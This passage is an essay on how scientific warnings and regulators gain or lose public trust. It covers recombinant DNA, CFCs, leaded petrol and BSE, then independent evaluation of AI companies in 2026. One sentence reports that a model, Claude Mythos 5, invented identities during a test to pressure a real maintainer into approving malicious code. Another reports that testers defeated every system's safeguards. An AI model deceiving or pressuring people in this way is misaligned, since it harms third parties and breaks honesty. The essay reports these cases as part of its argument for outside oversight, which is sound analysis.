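Critics suspected the scientists of trying to keep regulation in their own hands. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they were making public policy in private. They had decided which experiments to halt and when to restart them, and the Asilomar organisers had kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. The charge had some basis, since some participants feared that Congress would impose rules if they failed to agree. But it explains the conference better than the original letter, because hardly any politicians were thinking about regulating recombinant DNA before the scientists raised the alarm, and saying nothing would have been a safer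 way to keep them out.

### The Cambridge review board

Harvard's plan for a laboratory to do riskier experiments soon drew in politicians. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, loathed the university. According to Cambridge Day, he warned that something like "a Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory. The first public hearing was held on 23 June 1976. In the transcript, MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), his opening instructions tell the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople.

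On 7 July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments at levels P3 and P4, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. It also voted to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Some residents wanted a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. A letter from the City of Cambridge (1976) explains that the city manager rejected this because he expected it to create antagonism. He instead chose people from outside the dispute, including a doctor, a nurse and a structural engineer. Dalton writes in *DNA, Eventually* that the board had eight members and that its chairman, Daniel Hayes, ran a heating-oil business.

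The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than those of the NIH, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The additions included safety training for workers and a place for laboratory technicians on the committees that oversaw the research, according to the National Library of Medicine. The council rejected the complete ban that Vellucci had proposed, Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. It then adopted most of the board's recommendations, and Vellucci voted for them too.

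Nobody had yet seen an altered bacterium harm anyone, so the board members could not measure the danger. But they had time to question experts for hours and hear how opponents answered the same points, as few citizens do. The reactions of eight people don't show how a whole city would have responded to the same testimony. Still, the council, which had split 5–4 in July, voted unanimously seven months later, after people with no stake in the research had examined it.

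Scientists later concluded that they had at first overestimated the risk. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists judged that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. NIH researchers then tested the original worry by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH began to relax its rules in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter.

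The evidence on recombinant DNA is clearer than the evidence on the year 2000 problem. After the NIH relaxed its rules, thousands of laboratories did the experiments with few special precautions, and no epidemic followed.

Even so, the scientists were probably right to pause. Seven months was a short delay, and it gave them time to consider whether a new kind of organism could spread cancer. Cambridge's stricter local rules did not drive the industry away, and the city became a centre of biotechnology. Some people there argue that companies liked knowing exactly what the city required.

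### CFCs and the ozone layer

In June 1974, a month before Berg's letter appeared, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing near the ground breaks them down, so they drift upwards until strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom (Cl) then takes part in two reactions:

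- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys a molecule of ozone (O₃). The second frees the chlorine atom to destroy another. One atom can do this about 100,000 times before some other reaction removes it, so modest amounts of gas from spray cans could affect the whole planet.

Industry attacked the theory and sometimes the scientists who proposed it. The trade magazine *Aerosol Age* suggested that Rowland was working for the KGB, much as Pauling's opponents had called him a tool of the Soviet Union. Rowland later recalled that for about a decade he received few invitations to speak to chemistry departments or industrial groups. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, called for more research and promised to stop making them if credible evidence showed a threat to health, which left the company to decide what counted as credible.

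Aerosol sales in the United States fell before the government acted, and in 1975 the maker of Pledge furniture polish announced that it would remove CFCs from its sprays. The government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Shoppers could give up sprays without being sure that Rowland was right, because a roll-on deodorant cost about the same as a spray and worked about as well.

Refrigerators, air conditioners and foam had no such easy alternative, and manufacturers sold more CFCs for these uses. The US National Academy of Sciences also lowered its estimate of how much of the ozone continued emissions would eventually destroy, from about 16 per cent in 1979 to 2–4 per cent by 1984. DuPont had meanwhile cut back its search for substitutes.

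In May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third in the southern spring. Nobody had predicted this. Molina and Rowland had been right that chlorine destroys ozone, but they had not known that reactions on icy clouds over Antarctica would speed up the damage. NASA turned satellite readings into coloured maps of a "hole" that people could see without understanding the chemistry.

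Some scientists thought changes in the wind might have caused the ozone hole over Antarctica, and researchers flew instruments into it in August and September 1987 to find out. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September, before the researchers announced their results. The treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists led by NASA, concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the hole. It also found that ozone had decreased over the heavily populated parts of the northern hemisphere.

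### DuPont's change of position

DuPont accepted international limits on CFCs in 1986, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making them.

A critic can explain both steps by profit. CFCs were cheap, many companies made them, and they brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue. The replacements were harder to make and would sell for several times as much, but customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs were legal. A ban would create a market for them, and DuPont's large research department gave it a good chance of winning it. An international treaty also suited the company better than another American law, which would have left its European and Japanese competitors free to keep making CFCs.

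This argument works better for 1986 than for 1988. On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFC emissions. The Ozone Trends Panel reported on 15 March, and DuPont announced its withdrawal on 24 March. The evidence had changed in those 20 days, while DuPont's competitors and its prospects for selling replacements had hardly changed. The panel's report also made stricter laws and lawsuits more likely, so DuPont may have acted as much from prudence as from conscience. The expected profits probably explain why it could afford to keep its promise.

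Whatever DuPont's motives were, CFCs were destroying ozone. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined the treaty, and later amendments ended nearly all production. In a 2022 international assessment, scientists projected that the ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level by about 2066.

### Belief and action

The table compares the three warnings.

| | Fallout | Recombinant DNA | CFCs |
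|---|---|---|---|
| **Who warned** | Scientists outside the weapons programme | The researchers doing the work | Two university chemists |
| **What it cost them** | Pauling lost grants, a senior post and at times his passport | About seven months of research | Rowland lost invitations to speak |
| **What critics alleged** | Sympathy with communism | A wish to avoid outside regulation | Hostility to business, or work for the KGB |
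| **What outsiders could check** | Strontium-90 in milk and teeth | Very little at first | CFCs in the air, and later the loss of ozone |
| **When governments acted** | 1963 | 1976 | 1978 (US aerosols) and 1987 (treaty) |
| **What replaced the old practice** | Underground tests | Contained laboratories | Other sprays, then new chemicals |
| **How the warning looks now** | Right about exposure, with the number of deaths uncertain | Too pessimistic | Right, but too mild about Antarctica |

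Measurements seem to have helped people believe the warnings about fallout and CFCs. They cannot explain the response to recombinant DNA, where there was nothing to measure and the alarm came from the scientists with the most to lose from restrictions. Scientists who sacrificed more did not get a faster response either. Berg and his colleagues gave up the least and had national rules within two years, while Pauling and Rowland waited much longer.

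Governments acted when they had a tolerable alternative. They could keep testing nuclear weapons underground, scientists could continue their research in safer laboratories, and households could keep their refrigerators. When no alternative was ready, as with CFCs in refrigeration before 1985, years of credible warnings led to little action. Governments also need some confidence that other governments will comply, which is why the test ban covered only explosions they could detect from a distance.

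### Leaded petrol

These three warnings are a biased sample because all of them led to action. Looking only at them can make it seem that measurements and honest scientists are enough to make governments act, but in other cases people had both and governments still did nothing for decades.

In 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that was making the lead additive for petrol. The next year the physiologist Yandell Henderson and the doctor Alice Hamilton warned that exhaust fumes from leaded petrol would slowly poison the public. A government committee briefly studied drivers and garage workers and found no good grounds for a ban. The lead industry then paid for most of the research on leaded petrol for about 40 years.

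In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson reported that Americans carried roughly 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies, and he lost research funding after he spoke out. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman published a study of lead in the baby teeth of more than 2,000 Massachusetts children. The children with the most lead scored about four points lower on IQ tests than those with the least. Two researchers who had worked as expert witnesses for the lead industry later accused him of misconduct, and a university hearing cleared him.

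By then American refiners were already selling unleaded petrol, largely because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers had begun fitting in 1975 to meet new limits on smog. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, 96 years after Henderson and Hamilton's warning.

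## How regulators lose and regain credibility

American officials reassured people about nuclear fallout and leaded petrol, and later evidence contradicted them in both cases. People often rely on regulators to test warnings they cannot test themselves, so a regulator that is wrong about one danger may struggle to persuade them about the next.

### Why trust is easier to lose

Slovic studied how news changes trust by asking people how much each of 45 imaginary news events about a nuclear power plant would raise or lower their trust in its managers (*Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*, Slovic, 1998). Bad news, such as a cover-up of a safety problem, had a much larger effect than good news, such as careful training of staff. The respondents were college students, as *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* (2013) points out, and many people already disliked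 nuclear power. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that modern societies are full of things that destroy trust, and that this explains more of the conflict over risk than public ignorance does.

The imbalance can be sensible. Suppose a well-run plant has an accident on one day in 1,000, and a badly run plant on one day in 100. After an accident, someone who does not know which kind she lives near should multiply the odds that it is badly run by ten. After a day without an accident, she should divide those odds by only about 1.009, because both kinds of plant rarely have accidents. It would take about 254 such days to cancel out one accident.

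Later studies found limits to the tendency for bad news to affect trust more than good news. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, reported that it was weaker for general policies than for specific events, and that it depended on the hazard. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified (GM) food. Bad news again had more effect than good, but people also tended to interpret the news to fit their existing opinion of GM food. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, found that existing trust in the nuclear and food industries influenced how people interpreted new information. Existing trust therefore probably helps an institution survive some bad news, and distrust limits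 the credit it gets for good news.

People also seem to notice whether an institution can tell real dangers from imaginary ones. In *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, Eiser and White (2005) connected trust to signal detection theory, which grew out of wartime radar work. A radar operator who reports many enemy aircraft may be good at detecting them or just quick to raise the alarm, and the theory separates these two possibilities. Suppose three regulators each examine 100 dangerous products and 100 safe ones.

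| Regulator | Dangerous products it objects to | Safe products it objects to | Ability to tell them apart (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmist | 90 | 80 | 0.44 |
| Cautious | 90 | 30 | 1.81 |
| Relaxed | 70 | 10 | 1.81 |

To calculate *d′*, researchers convert a regulator's rates of objection to dangerous and safe products into standard deviations on a normal curve, then subtract the value for safe products from the value for dangerous ones. A regulator that guessed would score 0. The cautious and relaxed regulators are equally good at telling dangerous products from safe ones and differ only in how readily they object. The alarmist catches as many dangerous products as the cautious regulator, but its warnings are almost worthless because it objects to nearly every product.

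In *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, White and Eiser (2006) used this theory to design two experiments on how trust changes after eight types of event, including correct decisions and mistakes. People gave credit for good judgement. Not every mistake reduced trust, and one type increased it. An official who closes a beach over a suspected leak, finds none and promptly says so has made a mistake, but she has also been careful and honest.

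### Trust and confidence

The psychologists Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist distinguish trust from confidence, which surveys often combine. In their terms, trust is a willingness to rely on someone who seems to share one's values or intentions. Confidence is an expectation, based on experience or evidence, that things will go as they should. A passenger can have confidence in an airline with a good safety record while knowing nothing about its owners' values. A patient can trust a doctor who shares her wish to avoid surgery, even before she has seen any results.

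Earle and Siegrist reported in 2006 that when people think an issue is morally important, their view of an institution's values affects how they judge its performance. They may excuse an accident at an institution they think is on their side, and attribute a distrusted institution's long run without accidents to luck or concealment. If so, a better safety record alone cannot win over people who think a regulator works for the industry.

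### British beef

The British government damaged both trust and confidence by the way it handled bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which vets identified in 1986. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food had to protect people who ate beef, but it also looked after farmers' interests. Scientific advisers thought the risk to humans was remote, and in 1989 the government banned the use in human food of the parts of the cow most likely to be infectious. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, tried to show his confidence in British beef by feeding a burger to his four-year-old daughter, according to The Irish Times' *Avoiding a health scare led on to a national tragedy*.

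On 20 March 1996, ministers announced that BSE had probably spread to people as a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. According to The Independent, the first person to die of it was Stephen Churchill, aged 19, in May 1995. The variant has killed 178 people in Britain.

The public BSE Inquiry, led by the judge Lord Phillips, began in January 1998, according to its archived website, and reported in October 2000. It cleared the government of lying. Ministers and officials had believed the risk was remote and had worried that the public would overreact. But the inquiry called their campaign of reassurance a mistake and said the public felt betrayed when it learned the truth.

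Phillips also criticized officials for repeatedly saying that beef was safe without always explaining that its safety depended on slaughterhouses removing the parts that might be infectious. A listener could easily conclude that BSE was harmless to humans, and a slaughterhouse worker who thought so had less reason to cut out the spinal cord carefully. The Irish Times reported that between 1990 and 1996 the government never told the public that scientists had changed their assessment of the risk.

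*The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD* (2003) notes that the BSE inquiry faulted two successive chief medical officers for giving the impression that eating beef carried no risk. It also found that the chief medical officer had no "secure basis" for acting on the public's behalf when doing so would embarrass the government. Nick Brown, the agriculture minister in 2000, acknowledged that the official line had left no room for other views and that people had tended to treat dissenting scientists "with derision", Just Food reported.

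The government had already moved food safety from the agriculture ministry to the Food Standards Agency, which opened in April 2000, six months before the Phillips report. Just Food describes the agency as a response to the BSE crisis. The agency can publish the advice it gives to ministers, and its board meets in public. Its first chairman, Sir John Krebs, promised that vital information about food risks would never again be withheld, a pledge Just Food printed on the day of the Phillips report.

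Surveys give only a rough idea of what followed. The polling company MORI found that 63 per cent of Britons trusted scientists to tell the truth in both 1997 and 2000. MORI first asked the question in 1997, so there is no comparable figure from before the BSE announcement. In the Food Standards Agency's own surveys since 2020, between about two thirds and four fifths of people who know something about the agency have said they trust it to do its job. This is a good result, but it excludes people who have not heard of the agency, and it cannot separate the effect of openness from that of 20 years without a similar disaster.

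Sales are a poor substitute for such surveys. The National Farmers' Union said in 2000 that people were eating more beef than before 1996, according to Just Food. Shoppers may have come to trust the inspectors, or they may have bought more beef because it was cheap.

In a 2002 survey of British people, Poortinga and Pidgeon found that general trust in risk regulators and scepticism about them were separate attitudes, and that a person could hold both. They called this combination critical trust. Regulators may do better to aim for it than to try to win back the kind of trust that let people accept a minister eating a burger as evidence that beef was safe.

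### Cumbrian sheep farmers

The agriculture ministry had earlier lost credibility with some farmers too. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Ministers first said there would be no lasting problem, but in June they banned farmers from moving or slaughtering sheep in the worst affected areas. Scientists expected the ban to last three weeks. It became indefinite, and the last restrictions in Cumbria did not end until 2012.

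The scientists had based their forecast on clay soils, which hold caesium so tightly that plants absorb little of it. In the acid, peaty soil of the fells, grass kept absorbing caesium, so the sheep kept eating it.

Brian Wynne, the critic of the deficit model, interviewed the farmers about the advice they had received. Few could assess the radiochemistry, so they judged how the scientists behaved. They had heard the scientists give one forecast and then a different one with equal confidence. They had also watched scientists test a soil treatment by penning sheep in small plots. Farmers warned that hill sheep would lose condition in pens, and the scientists eventually abandoned the experiment.

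Many farmers suspected that some of the caesium had come from the nearby nuclear site at Sellafield, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. They remembered how secretive the authorities had been about the fire. Officials insisted that the caesium came from Chernobyl, but later analysis attributed about half of it to older sources, including weapons tests and Sellafield.

The farmers in Wynne's study knew less physics than the scientists but more about sheep, and they took the scientists' ignorance of sheep as a sign that the rest of their work was careless too. A survey of scientific knowledge would miss this reasoning, but interviews in one district cannot show how common it is. The farmers were also losing money, which gave them another reason to resent the officials, and nobody compared them with similar farmers whom officials had consulted properly.

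### Does trust come first?

When British newspapers attacked GM crops as "Frankenstein foods" in 1999, many observers blamed BSE, reasoning that people who no longer trusted food regulators were bound to reject a new kind of food. In 2005, Poortinga and Pidgeon used three sets of British survey data to question whether distrust of regulators came before rejection of GM food.

Researchers have compared two explanations for why people who trust regulators tend to find GM food more acceptable. In the first, trust in regulators makes GM food seem less risky, which makes it more acceptable. In the second, people start with a general liking or dislike of GM food, which shapes their views of both the risk and the regulators. The explanations make different predictions about people who find GM food equally acceptable. If trust and perceived risk have a correlation of −0.4 in the whole population,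 and perceived risk and acceptability have a correlation of −0.63, the first explanation predicts a correlation of about −0.32 between trust and perceived risk within this group. The second predicts a correlation close to zero.

The real data fitted the second explanation better. Poortinga and Pidgeon concluded that trust in the regulators was more a sign that people accepted GM food than a cause of it. This finding extends the affect heuristic from technologies to the institutions that oversee them. Surveys taken at one time cannot prove which came first, and trust may matter more for a technology that people have no feelings about yet. But if people distrust a regulator because they dislike the technology, making the regulator more open may not change their minds. Some of the distrust of AI companies' leaders may likewise come from dislike of AI.

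The British government tried consulting the public in the summer of 2003, when it sponsored a national debate called GM Nation?, with more than 600 public meetings. About 37,000 people returned questionnaires, and more than half of them said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. These respondents had chosen to take part, so the team evaluating the debate also surveyed a representative sample. In that survey, 36 per cent opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it and 39 per cent did neither.

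The debate did not clearly change any decision. In March 2004 the government rejected a general ban. It approved one type of GM maize with conditions, but opposed the GM beet and oilseed rape it had tested because farm trials suggested that growing them would harm wildlife. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks and said the conditions made it uneconomic. Ministers learned from the debate how strongly its participants felt, but there is no good evidence that it raised trust in regulators. The Cambridge review board had heard far fewer people, but a council was waiting to vote on its recommendations.

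### Outside checks on AI companies

AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own models and can usually decide who sees it. In August 2026, Anthropic gave access to METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates advanced AI. Over 11 weeks, METR's staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR, which took no payment, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

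METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In August, Anthropic had published a report putting the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR also read a confidential version, in which Anthropic called it plausible that it had already passed that point. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

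Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say so, and listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That could well be true, and a company that fears a race has a respectable motive, as well as a commercial one, for not speeding up its rivals.

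Reviewers with deeper access published less complete accounts. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on an internal company report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. When METR saw far more information, it could publish a smaller share of what mattered.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, asked for the full METR report. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. If the committee got one, the public would still not see the evidence but would no longer have to rely on METR alone.

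*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) answers "No." The essay quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties could not audit a client. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Friendships are harder to rule out in a small field. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

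However, METR has criticized Anthropic more than once. In May, METR (2026) said that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticizing redactions, which makes its criticism more credible. Its favourable findings are weaker evidence, because an evaluator that wanted to be invited back might report them anyway.

Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. When Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and other work, METR could not require the company to go through with it.

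A regulator that reports improvements as well as failures gives people some evidence that it can tell the two apart. Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models before release, and a minister confirmed in December that this work continues (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). The institute reported both kinds of result in its Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025. Its testers had got round the safeguards of every system they tried, but defeating a safeguard against biological misuse took ten minutes in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

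The institute's own tests can also go wrong. During one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny. The institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm.

The institute relies on companies to cooperate. In September, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) proposed asking the companies whether pre-release testing should be compulsory. The institute is also part of a government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain, which gives it a milder version of the agriculture ministry's double role. The MP Chi Onwurah objected in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, planned to keep chairing a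 public research agency while working for Anthropic.

The United States has been more secretive. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records, as Allen (2026) describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The government first handed over 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought revealed very little. On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found in response to a narrower request, including the seven-page framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release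 Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government withheld them despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

Some secrecy is reasonable because a company that knew the test questions could train a model to pass them. But Protect Democracy had also asked who the government's "trusted partners" were and what law the framework was based on. People who don't know who is testing a model, or under what legal authority, have little reason to be reassured when it passes.

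The table compares these arrangements as of early December 2026, with the Food Standards Agency for reference.

| | Independence | Access | Publication | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Medium: unpaid, but has social ties and needs the company's consent | High: internal data and staff | Medium: conclusions, without most of the key evidence | None |
| **UK AI Security Institute** | Medium: separate from the companies, but part of a government that wants their investment | Medium: models before release, if companies agree | Medium: selected findings | Low: cannot block a release itself |
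| **US testing framework** | Unknown | Unknown | Very low | Unclear: the legal basis is secret |
| **Food Standards Agency** | Fairly high: separate from the farming ministry | High: inspectors in slaughterhouses | High: open board meetings and published advice | High: can withdraw a slaughterhouse's approval |

### What raises belief

The evidence is strongest for independence. In the persuasion experiments, speakers gained credibility when they had no obvious stake in what they said or spoke against their own interests. Those experiments tested individual speakers, though. The Food Standards Agency's good ratings are consistent with the same effect in an institution but don't establish it.

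The evidence on whether publication increases trust is mixed. White and Eiser's work suggests that people reward openness about mistakes. But when the political scientist Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues tested government transparency in the Netherlands and South Korea, they found that it had little effect on trust and sometimes reduced it. People who read more about how an institution works may find more to dislike. Publishing the evidence still lets other experts check it, which should make the conclusions more accurate even if trust doesn't increase.

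Access to internal data is the least studied of these factors. An evaluator who has seen such data seems to deserve more belief than one who has not, but no experiment appears to have tested whether laypeople notice the difference. Nor has anyone shown that reports from METR or the British institute have changed what the public believes about AI. Eighty-six per cent of Americans want AI companies to meet independent safety standards, but they might still doubt an evaluator who said a company had met them.

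One survey result suggests that the power to act builds trust. The only good news in Slovic's survey that substantially raised students' trust was the creation of an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down. The board was hypothetical, and a real one might have disappointed them by never using its power or by using it too often. METR and the AI Security Institute have no comparable authority over an AI company.
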